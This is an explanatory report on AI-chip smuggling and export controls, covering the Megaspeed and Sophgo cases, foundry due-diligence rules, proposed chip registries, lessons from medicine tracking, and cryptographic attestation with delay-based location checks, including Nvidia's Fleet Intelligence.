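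Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025. Authorities found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence connected with the declarations. Megaspeed said the investigation had ended without action against it, but the Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November 2026 that police were still investigating the company and six people. Malaysia is examining whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips. Its prime minister said there was no evidence that any had left the country.

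On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. They include Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned Singapore firm that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. BIS cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced computing products, The Free Press Journal reports. It can list a company for such a risk without proving that the company has diverted anything. BIS will probably refuse any application for a licence to supply the listed companies. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs but hasn't said how many it owns.

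Nobody has publicly traced a particular chip from Megaspeed to China. The closest evidence comes from Shanghai, where a company called Shanghai Shuoyao used a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan. Bloomberg's report, published in the Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, says the loan documents gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. Gigabyte would not say who bought the rack from it. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, and in 2024 Megaspeed used a picture of the planned Shanghai site to describe its own largest data centre to investors. But Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the rack there. Gigabyte's sales records would at least identify the first buyer, which research into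 Megaspeed's shareholders could not do.

A provider can have little incentive to check its customers even when nobody suspects it of smuggling. According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, was running about $100 million worth of hardware when it was reported to be acquiring $2.5 billion worth of chips for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. A company in that position knows who its customer is, but would find it very expensive to turn the customer away.

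### Chips outside the cloud

Cloud providers begin checking a customer's identity when the customer opens an account, so they miss a developer that buys chips and runs them in its own building. This is normal and lawful for some of the largest AI companies. The chip seller can check the buyer at purchase but usually doesn't learn about a later resale.

Cloud companies' identity checks also miss smuggled chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) repeats a report, based on unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips in China. According to the report, data centres in countries that permitted the sale installed the chips, the server makers inspected them, and the machines were then dismantled and shipped to China. Nvidia said at the time that it had seen nothing to substantiate such "phantom data centers". If the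 report is right, the buyers passed both an identity check and a physical inspection, and no cloud company had DeepSeek as a customer for those chips.

The owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty in connection with a scheme to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s to China, and prosecutors charged two other men in December 2025. Savov reports in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* that warehouses in the United States allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up brand, "Sandkyan".

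### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

A false identity can enter the chain even earlier, when a foundry accepts a design. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a chip made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US export controls. Reuters then reported that the chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines.

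TSMC knew Sophgo's name and had its design and orders, but apparently didn't know where the finished chips would go. It suspended shipments to Sophgo and notified the US government. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and Huawei said TSMC had made no chips for it since the US restrictions of 2020. How the chips got into Huawei's processors is still not publicly established. In April 2025, Reuters reported an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of the matching design.

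The teardown worked because a chip carries physical traces of its manufacture, such as its layout and dimensions, which don't depend on anyone's paperwork. One processor was enough to show that something was wrong. But the teardown could reveal only the manufacturer, and connecting the chip with Sophgo required TSMC's order records. A teardown also can't happen until someone gets the finished product, and by then the foundry may have delivered many more.

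TSMC would have had difficulty discovering the problem from the design. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in January 2025 that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's confidential design file, and that even with the file, a foundry can have difficulty telling how powerful the chip will be. The agency had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. It had since found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have a different company package it into something more powerful.

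The due-diligence rule of January 2025 makes the foundry rely less on what its customer says. It applies to logic chips made with advanced processes, roughly those of the 16-nanometre generation and later. The foundry must presume that such a chip is an export-controlled AI chip and needs a licence for any destination in the world. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- the designer is "approved" or "authorized";
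- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other restricted countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors;
- an approved packaging firm confirms the same thing.

The transistor limit rises in later years for products without high-bandwidth memory. BIS chose transistor counts because foundries and packaging firms can verify them, whereas performance claims come mainly from the designer.

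Approval requires a review by several US agencies, which consider the company's ownership, export control record and ability to prevent diversion. The first list had 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 packaging firms. A designer cannot be approved if it is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent there. "Authorized" status was meant for companies not yet reviewed. Until 13 April 2026, a designer qualified if it was headquartered in Taiwan or a listed partner country, had no location or ultimate parent in a restricted country, and agreed to give the foundry information for BIS. Since then, it must also have applied for approval, and the status ends 180 days after the application.

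For each authorized designer, the foundry fills in a vetting form. The questions cover whether the company is legitimate, whether it or any other party appears on a government screening list, and whether there are warning signs, such as a freight company as the final destination or a buyer that offers too much money. If a "yes" is unresolved, the foundry has to investigate before going ahead. Every quarter, the foundry reports to BIS the designer's details and the model and quantity of the chips it sold.

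Under this rule, TSMC would have had to treat Sophgo's chip as controlled unless TSMC or an approved packaging firm confirmed a low transistor count. Sophgo's own description of the chip would no longer have been enough. A Chinese company could still try to order through a designer in Taiwan or Singapore whose papers hid the connection. Authorized status depends on the same ownership information that front companies falsify, which is presumably why BIS put a time limit on that status.

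### Evidence from banking

Banks have used identity checks for far longer than cloud companies, but nobody has directly measured how much crime the checks catch. The usual substitute is the share of criminal money that governments recover. In a 2011 report, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that authorities in the European Union ultimately confiscated 1.1% of criminal proceeds. Ronald Pol estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that the whole anti-money-laundering system reduced criminal finances by less than 0.1% and cost over a hundred times what it recovered.

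These figures are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. They are also weak evidence about identity checks in particular. A bank may report a suspicious client and the police may do nothing, or the check may persuade a criminal not to open an account, and seizure statistics would capture neither. The figures are good evidence that the system as a whole stops little criminal money, but they don't show that 99% of criminals get past the identity check.

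In an experiment for *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up untraceable companies. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards require such firms to identify their customers, but in 48% of replies the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. The result applies almost unchanged to AI compute, because a chip smuggler can buy a shell company from the same kinds of firms.

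The recovery rates apply less well to chip sales. A bank looks for suspicious transfers among millions of ordinary ones, while a seller of AI chips has far fewer customers and can spend weeks on a single large order. A $120 million purchase by an unknown company is also more conspicuous than a $9,000 deposit. A determined chip seller should therefore be able to do better than banks, but it is not known whether sellers do. The US government said in November 2026 that it had charged 17 people in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling, but there is no reliable total to compare that with.

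Banks have the same conflict of interest as computing providers, because both earn money from the customers they are supposed to refuse. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024 after leaving about 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years, according to the Justice Department. The bank had a compliance department and written procedures throughout.

Smugglers can also try again after a refusal. Suppose that sellers catch 90% of front companies, much better than anything the banking evidence would suggest, and that each attempt is independent of the others. A smuggler who sets up ten companies then has a probability of

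$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

of getting at least one through. If the sellers told one another about the companies they refused, the later attempts would be easier to catch. Otherwise the smuggler loses little more than a registration fee each time, and a single success can deliver thousands of chips.

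## How are chips registered and followed from factory to data centre?

A hardware record can show where chips went after a front company received them, which research into the company's owners can't. People have to update the record whenever a chip moves, so they need to be able to tell one chip from thousands of others of the same model.

### What identifies a chip

The simplest identifier is a printed label on the board or server case, with the model and serial number, often as a barcode. A customs officer or warehouse worker can scan it without switching the hardware on. But anyone can print another label or move the original, so a label that matches the paperwork is good evidence that nobody has mixed up two boxes but weak evidence against smuggling. In one US smuggling case, the defendants allegedly used hair dryers to remove and attach labels, according to the Washington Examiner opinion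 piece *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

Software can also read the board's serial number. Nvidia's standard management program displays this number, which should match the printed one, and a second identifier for the GPU itself that appears on no label. An operator can collect both from every running machine in a data centre within minutes. But the numbers are only text, and the operator controls the computer that lists them, so the operator could sell 1,000 chips and keep reporting their numbers. The serial number also belongs to the board, so if a workshop solders the processor on to another board, the processor takes on that board's number.

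A secret key is much harder to copy. Nvidia writes a different private key into the silicon of each H100 during manufacture and certifies the matching public key. The chip can then sign a message without revealing its private key. This is the basis of attestation, a cryptographic proof of which chip signed the message. To make a second chip produce the same signature, an attacker would have to extract the key. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat such protections, but argues that most attacks would leave damage that an inspector could find. A chip has to be powered on to use its key, however, so the key would not have helped with Megaspeed's unopened boxes.

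Servers and racks have their own serial numbers. Reporters used the number on the rack in Shanghai to trace it to its manufacturer, but they couldn't tell from it whether the 72 chips inside were the original ones. A registry therefore has to link each chip to the machine that contains it, and someone has to update the link when a technician swaps a chip.

### The life of a registry entry

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database with each chip's serial number, ownership history, place of use, declared purpose and transfers between organisations or across borders. In practice an entry would need a few more fields:

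- the model and its TPP, so that the keeper can add up a company's computing power;
- the serial number of the server;
- the holder's company registration number, because two spellings of one name could otherwise look like two holders;
- a status, such as "in transit", "installed" or "scrapped";
- the date of each change, who reported it and on what evidence.

The declared purpose is the least reliable field because it relies on what the holder says. Most of the other fields change at particular events, and someone can check the chip at each event.

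| Event | Change to the entry | Who can report it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | New entry with identifier, model and date | Packaging firm or designer |
| Packaging into a server | Server's serial number added | Server maker |
| Sale | New holder; status "in transit" | Seller and buyer |
| Transfer | New holder, new place or both | Old and new holders |
| Installation | Address and position in the data centre; status "installed" | Operator |
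| Failure | Status "failed"; link to the replacement chip | Operator and manufacturer |
| Destruction | Entry closed but kept | Owner and recycling firm |

Both the seller and the buyer need to report a sale to the registry. Otherwise, a distributor could record a sale to a respectable company and ship the chips elsewhere. Ideally, the buyer would confirm with a signature from each chip's key, but a reseller that moves sealed servers through a warehouse will scan the labels rather than unpack and start every server. Between the server maker and the data centre, where shell companies and distributors do most of their smuggling, the registry therefore depends on labels, which are the easiest identifier to fake.

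Installation is the first good chance to correct this, because the machines are running and the operator can read the numbers inside them. An operator that finds 40 chips whose numbers don't match the sales record can report the mismatch before accepting the delivery.

Chip failures are common and easy to overlook. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on 16,384 H100s, during which faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faulty GPU memory another 72 times. If each of these 220 faults had led to a replacement, Meta would have replaced chips at a rate of about 9% a year. The real rate was probably lower, since a restart fixes some faults. Even at 3%, an operator with 90,000 chips would send back 2,700 a year, and the manufacturer might repair some of them and ship them to other customers. A dishonest operator could also report working chips as broken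 and sell them, so reports of failure or destruction need confirmation from someone else, such as the manufacturer that received the returned part.

The registry also shows whom to ask when a chip disappears. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a chain of custody in which the latest recorded holder is responsible for a diverted chip. This gives distributors a strong reason to report each sale quickly and insist that the buyer confirm it. The rule works less well when the latest holder is a shell company that has since dissolved. Regulators could instead hold the seller responsible until an operator confirms installation, but honest distributors would then bear the risk of their customers' delays.

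### Who would keep the registry?

Several people have proposed chip registries, for different purposes. Shavit wanted governments to be able to check whether anyone had broken an agreed rule on training large models. Under his plan, an international consortium of governments keeps a directory of who owns each specialised data-centre chip. Tracking begins before the chips are finished. Inspectors monitor the factories, and each company that holds a wafer, or a die cut from it, is responsible if it goes missing. When a chip reaches its final owner, the consortium enters its identifier in the directory, and the owner must report any resale or damage. The scheme excludes gaming cards and might also exclude the few data-centre chips that individuals buy.

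Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips, either at the data centre or at a neutral site, comparing each serial number with the directory and looking for signs of tampering. A missing chip might mean that the owner had secretly sold it. Shavit estimated that with 10 million chips in the world, about 232,000 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The estimate assumes that chips keep logs of their own activity, which a registry alone would not provide. Without those logs, an inspector could confirm who held a chip but not what it had computed.

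Asterisk's essay suggests a government agency as the most plausible keeper of a chip register, but also mentions an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog. The keeper would start from the manufacturers' existing numbers, update a chip's entry whenever it changed hands, and track damaged and retired chips. The essay compares this to the registers for cars, shares and nuclear material. It doesn't settle who would have to send the updates, which is the hardest question once chips leave the factory.

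In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, evaluated a chip registry that the United States could set up by itself and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would keep. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so only two or three vendors would have to register what they made. Convergence Analysis found clear precedents for making American companies report transfers, for example of military goods, but none for requiring reports of sales between two foreign companies. To cover those sales, the United States would have to expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American chips. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this as surveillance, and thought BIS would need more funding from Congress to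 run the registry.

According to the same evaluation, most other designers of AI chips rented out access to their chips instead of selling them. A registry that begins with the first sale would miss these chips. Registering chips at manufacture would avoid this.

The proposal for OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, gives the most detail on how a chip register would run day to day. OHGOOD would be an international non-profit body, and its register would cover any chip that could contribute significantly to training a high-risk model. The proposal does not settle whether to include borderline chips. Removing an entry later is easier than finding a chip that nobody registered, but companies and governments might accept a narrower register more readily. Manufacturers would submit identifiers for new chips automatically. Buyers and sellers would both confirm each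 transfer, perhaps within seven days, and would prove their identity once, when they opened an account. A chip sold to a low-risk owner could leave the register, but the retailer's order number would stay on file. By default, anyone could read the register.

| Proposal | Keeper | Chips covered | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Consortium of governments | Specialised data-centre chips | Each holder from the wafer onwards |
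| Asterisk | Probably a government agency | Advanced AI chips, such as A100s and H100s | Left open |
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | High-end AI chips | Two or three vendors, then companies that transfer chips |
| OHGOOD | International non-profit | Chips useful for training high-risk models | Manufacturers, then buyers and sellers |

OHGOOD might also collect a deposit of, say, 5% of a chip's price from the manufacturer and repay it over the next five years to whoever holds the chip. The electric appliance company that bought 2,400 H100s for $120 million paid $50,000 per chip, including the servers, and even on that full amount the deposit would be only $2,500. A careless company would probably update its records to get the money back, but a smuggler could accept the small loss.

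The government that imposes export controls is the natural keeper of a registry limited to its own country's exports, because it can refuse licences to companies that don't report. China would be unlikely to give BIS a full list of its chips, so a registry that supports a treaty needs a keeper that both sides accept, and no such body exists.

Malaysia receives AI chips but has no record of its own of who imports them. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* quotes the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as telling Parliament on 1 December 2026 that "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of importers. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose how many GPUs subject to US export controls they import,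 and that the government expects to present a bill in 2027. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) notes that the minister had not said whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers. With only a count, an official could notice that 500 GPUs were missing but could not identify them if they turned up elsewhere.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, comes closest to an American registry. As introduced in 2025, it would allow the Commerce Department to record each covered chip's location and end user, and to make licence holders supply the information, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package.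 The November 2026 rule already requires companies with US headquarters to report monthly if they receive chips without a licence in any of five countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Balancing the stock

The keeper of a registry can test it much as a shop tests its accounts, by comparing what came in with what is left. Suppose that manufacturers report making 100,000 chips of one model. Operators report 90,000 installed, shippers have 4,000 in transit, and owners have scrapped 1,000. That leaves

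$$100{,}000 - 90{,}000 - 4{,}000 - 1{,}000 = 5{,}000$$

chips to explain. If they are H100s, their combined TPP is 80 million, more than six times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

Most of these chips may have an innocent explanation. They could be distributors' stock, operators' spares, parts returned to the manufacturer, or chips that an operator installed last week and has not yet reported. If the registry contains only totals, investigators can do little except ask everyone to count again. With individual identifiers, they can list the 5,000 chips and sort them by latest holder. Perhaps 3,200 reached distributors in the past month and 1,000 are with the manufacturer for repair. The other 800 might belong to a single trading company that took delivery a year ago and no longer answers letters. The investigation should start with those 800, which exceed the 12 million TPP threshold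 by themselves.

A gap of zero wouldn't prove that every chip was where it was reported to be. The balance would stay the same if an operator sold 2,000 chips but still reported them as installed, or if an owner falsely reported them as scrapped. Mistakes can also hide a loss. If two companies both report the same 1,000 chips after a sale, the total is 1,000 too high, and another 1,000 could disappear without widening the gap. Identifiers expose this double counting because the same identifiers appear under two holders.

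Someone therefore has to check that the reported chips exist. A draft of the Chip Security Act (House Rules Committee, 2025) lists periodic audits or inventories at the end user's site among the possible security measures. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends random audits of suppliers from the factory to the data centre, on the grounds that a frontier training run needs so many chips that nobody would have to inspect them all. Random audits are a reasonable way to detect the diversion of tens of thousands of chips, but they are much less likely to find a missing box of eight.

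### Old chips and chips made elsewhere

When a new registry starts, an unknown number of chips will already be in use. Shavit wrote in 2023 that manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips, and that governments might be unable to find many of them. Sellers' records would identify the first buyers, who could declare which chips they still had, but companies that had resold chips informally might not know where those chips were.

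Shavit expected these chips to matter less as faster ones replaced them. But according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), developers are learning to train a model on a mix of different chips, so they could add old, unregistered chips to new, registered ones and pass a threshold without the regulator noticing. For example, 700 registered H100s have a TPP of 11.2 million. Adding 200 unregistered A100s, at about 5,000 each, would bring the total to 12.2 million, past a threshold of 12 million.

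One way to limit the confusion is to register every chip of a new generation from the first day of production. An inspector who found an unregistered chip of that generation would know that something was wrong because, unlike an A100, it could not have been made before registration began.

Chips made outside the scheme never enter the stock balance, so checking it for missing chips would not reveal them. The largest known source of such chips is China's own industry. A January analysis by the think tank CNAS (2026) described almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips as over twice the expected 2026 output of Chinese factories, which puts that output below 450,000. A US registry would not list these chips unless China chose to report them.

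Chips can also leave a participating factory under a false customer name. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million TSMC chips through front companies. Huawei says TSMC has made no chips for it since the 2020 restrictions. A registry might have listed each of those chips correctly but under the wrong customer. Sastry and colleagues propose an audited international registry, but they also warn that tracking could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips", according to Flaherty's *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*.

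Regulators can search for undeclared chips by looking for buildings that could house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a separate register of data centres, perhaps covering every site that uses more than one megawatt, roughly the demand of 1,000 H100s. That could mean registering tens of thousands of sites, most of which house ordinary servers. Shavit proposes that governments monitor the trade in lithography machines to find new chip factories before they start production.

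### What happened with medicines

Governments have already required an industry to number its products individually and track them through the supply chain. In 2011 the European Union adopted its Falsified Medicines Directive to keep fake medicines out of pharmacies. Manufacturers of most prescription medicines now print a unique code on every pack and upload it to a shared system of databases. The pharmacy scans the pack when it dispenses the medicine, and the system marks the code as used. If someone scans the code again, the pharmacist gets an alert.

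The system started in February 2019, almost eight years after the directive, and Italy and Greece could wait until 2025. At first it produced many false alerts. Some manufacturers had failed to upload their codes, some pharmacies scanned a pack twice, and some scanners changed capital letters to lowercase because their keyboard settings were wrong. Regulators in several countries let pharmacies dispense despite the alerts while companies corrected their data. A chip registry would probably go through a similar period, during which a smuggler's false entry would be hard to tell from an honest mistake.

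The United States chose a different design, with no central database, in its Drug Supply Chain Security Act of November 2013. Each company passes electronic records to the next owner along with the medicine, and investigators can ask the companies to trace a pack. Manufacturers had four years to start printing codes, and the Food and Drug Administration gave them one more. Full electronic tracing of individual packs was due in November 2023. As that date approached, many companies still couldn't exchange records reliably. Boxes arrived without their data, or with data for different packs, and a distributor that followed the law strictly would have had to hold back genuine medicines that patients needed. The agency postponed enforcement for a year and then granted further exemptions, which for small pharmacies ran until November 2026.

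*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. That may be realistic for a first list, since a few companies design nearly all the chips and most buyers run data centres with good inventory software. Medicine makers, by contrast, had to change thousands of packaging lines and connect tens of thousands of pharmacies. But the American experience with medicines is a better guide to how long it takes before every reseller sends accurate records on time.

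Scanning the European codes has also exposed fakes. In October 2023 the European Medicines Agency warned that fake pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic had reached wholesalers in packs with copies of genuine serial numbers. When the packs were scanned, the system showed those numbers as inactive. An honest buyer could detect a copied chip serial number in the same way by looking it up in a registry, if the real chip was listed as scrapped or installed elsewhere.

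A smuggler's customer usually has no reason to look up the chips. Patients and pharmacists benefit from scanning a pack of medicine because they want to avoid fakes, but the buyer of a diverted H100 is getting a genuine product and would prefer that nobody scanned it. Medicines also expire, so the European Union could let pharmacies sell packs without codes if they were made before February 2019, knowing that nearly all of them would be gone within a few years. An unregistered chip can work for much longer, and its owner decides when to retire it.

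## How can a chip prove which one it is and where it is?

Buyers of diverted chips have good reason not to report them, so a registry keeper needs a check that doesn't rely on the holder's word. If a chip contains a secret key, the keeper can use the internet to send it a message that only that chip can sign correctly, and time the reply. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay puts an upper limit on how far away it can be.

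### Attestation step by step

Attestation relies on the private key that the maker writes into each chip. The maker also signs a certificate, a short file that contains the matching public key and states which chip it belongs to. The verifier may be a regulator, the maker or a company working for either.

1. The verifier generates a new random number and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip adds a description of its own state, such as the version of its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), and signs the whole message with its private key.
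3. The verifier receives the signed message and the chip's certificate.
4. Using the maker's public key, the verifier checks that the maker really issued the certificate.
5. Using the chip's public key, the verifier checks the signature on the message.
6. The verifier confirms that the message contains the random number it has just sent, that the maker hasn't cancelled the certificate, and that the firmware is an approved version.

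The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old answer. Without it, an owner could record one valid answer, sell the chip and send in the recording every month. A 256-bit random number has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, so in practice the verifier will never send the same one twice.

When every step succeeds, the verifier knows that a particular chip's key just signed a message, but not where the chip is. An owner in Shanghai could put an ordinary computer in Malaysia, have it forward the verifier's request to the chip in Shanghai, and send back the valid signature from a Malaysian internet address. The verifier can detect this only by timing the exchange.

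### Measuring distance by delay

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum but only about 200 km in optical fibre, because glass slows it down. The signal has to travel to the chip and back. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

$$d = \frac{200 \times t}{2} = 100t \text{ km}$$

from the server that sent the question. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km.

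| Round trip | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The right-hand column is safer to use against a rich smuggler, who could afford radio or laser links through air or space, which are faster than fibre. No link can exceed the limit in that column.

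An owner can easily make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its answer. Making it look nearer would require the answer to arrive sooner than light could carry it. The owner can't send the answer early, because it has to include a random number that the chip hasn't yet received.

Suppose a licence says that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the verifier has a server in nearby Singapore. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. A signal would take at least 20 milliseconds to travel there and back through fibre, and at least 13 by any means. If the chip's reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is not in China, even if the owner has relayed the signal through other computers. Transformer quotes Grunewald as saying of a chip in Malaysia that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

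Most signals on a real network take longer than the formula suggests, because cables follow coastlines and roads, and messages queue at busy routers. The delay for a chip 50 km away might therefore show only that it is within 400 km. The verifier can repeat the measurement a hundred times and keep the shortest result, because congestion only adds time. If the shortest result is still 25 milliseconds, the verifier can't confirm that the chip is in Johor, but the delay doesn't show that it is in China either, so someone has to find out why the signal took so long.

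The chip also needs time to compute its signature, and every millisecond of computing adds 100 km to the possible distance. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but if it subtracts 20 milliseconds and a smuggler finds a way to sign in 5, the chip could be 1,500 km farther away than the verifier calculates. A safer method, which cryptographers call distance bounding, separates timing from signing. The chip first commits to a secret string of random bits. The verifier then sends bits of its own, and the chip combines each one with a secret bit and returns the result at once. The verifier times only these replies. Afterwards, with no time limit, the chip reveals its string and signs a record of the whole exchange.

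### Why the verifier needs several servers

A circle with a radius of 1,000 km around Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia, but also Jakarta and the Thai island of Phuket. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip must also be within 200 km of that city, which rules out Jakarta and Phuket. Each additional server can shrink the area further, and also helps when another server breaks down or has a slow connection.

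The servers have to be close to where the chips are supposed to be. If the verifier's only server is in Taipei, an honest chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 3,200 km away, would take at least 32 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler with a chip in Shanghai, only about 700 km from Taipei, could delay its answer by 25 milliseconds and look just like a customer in Kuala Lumpur. Adding more distant servers wouldn't prevent this, because the smuggler could choose a different delay for each and fake a convincing position. A server in Kuala Lumpur would, because it could require an answer within 2 milliseconds, which is too fast for a chip in Shanghai.

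Checking a chip's location is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need an answer from the chip within about one millisecond to rule out that it is across the border. An ordinary connection within the city can take up much of that time. The verifier might have to put a server in the data centre itself, and would then have to make sure that nobody moved the server along with the chips.

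### What happens if the key leaves the chip

Timing works only if no other device can produce the chip's signature. If a smuggler extracts the private key and copies it to an ordinary computer in Johor, that computer can sign each random number and answer in 2 milliseconds, so the verifier would see nothing wrong even though the chip is running in China.

Extracting a key is laborious, and since every chip has its own, a smuggler with 2,400 chips would have to do it 2,400 times. A firmware flaw could be much worse. If it let an owner obtain signatures or keys through software, the same attack might work on every chip of that model until the maker issued an update and the owner installed it, which a smuggler would have little reason to do.

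In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between them, without a stored key. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised previously measured chips with up to 100% accuracy. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) also describes an experiment that produced unique identifiers for Nvidia H200s from manufacturing variations and random numbers. Small tests are weak evidence of how well fingerprinting would work on a large fleet, where even 99.9% accuracy would mean misidentifying about 100 of 100,000 chips. A usable fingerprint must also stay recognisable as heat and age change how the chip behaves.

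### How precise is it?

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares several ways to locate a chip and finds measuring delay the most promising. The main alternative it covers is satellite positioning (GPS), which is far more precise but easier to fake, and GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. IAPS considers delay precise enough for export control, where the question is usually which country a chip is in.

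Published error figures support this for most countries. A separate paper of the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and cites research from 2022 with a median error below 100 km. A regulator also has to worry about the largest errors, since they cause the false alarms. According to El Español, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, concluded that the error would hardly fall below about 20 km even in the best conditions. That distance corresponds to a fifth of a millisecond. So the method could show that a chip had gone from Singapore to China, but perhaps not that it had moved between data centres in Singapore.

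The method has also been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google. Transformer calls the demonstration successful but gives no error figure. It is good evidence that an existing chip can take part in such an exchange without new hardware, but it doesn't show how often the method would go wrong across thousands of sites.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now sells a product based on a related idea. It introduced the product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres and made it generally available in May 2026. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. As TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains, the agent can read data from the chips but not change anything, and it sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

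The operator sees the results on a dashboard that covers anything from its worldwide fleet to a single machine. According to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the agent reports each chip's location, power use, temperature, workload, and memory and connection speeds, as well as whether all the servers run the same software. Most of this is useful to the operator because it helps find an overheating rack or a slow cable before it disrupts a training run.

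The location part broadly resembles the method described above. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that, when Nvidia was still demonstrating the feature privately, one of its officials said the feature estimated a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), citing the technology site The Register, adds that a certificate built into each chip at the factory is used to sign the data, including the network delay.

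The operator can't shorten the delay if Nvidia's server measures it. But if the agent measures it on the operator's computer, a dishonest operator could alter the number before the chip signs it, so the signature wouldn't prove that the number is true. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

According to TecnoAndroid, Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. H100s have the necessary keys, but an operator's report on them through Fleet Intelligence would apparently rely on identifiers that software can copy. Many known smuggling cases involve these older chips.

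Participation was voluntary at first, so Jacobs thought the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* repeats a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Nvidia still didn't automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

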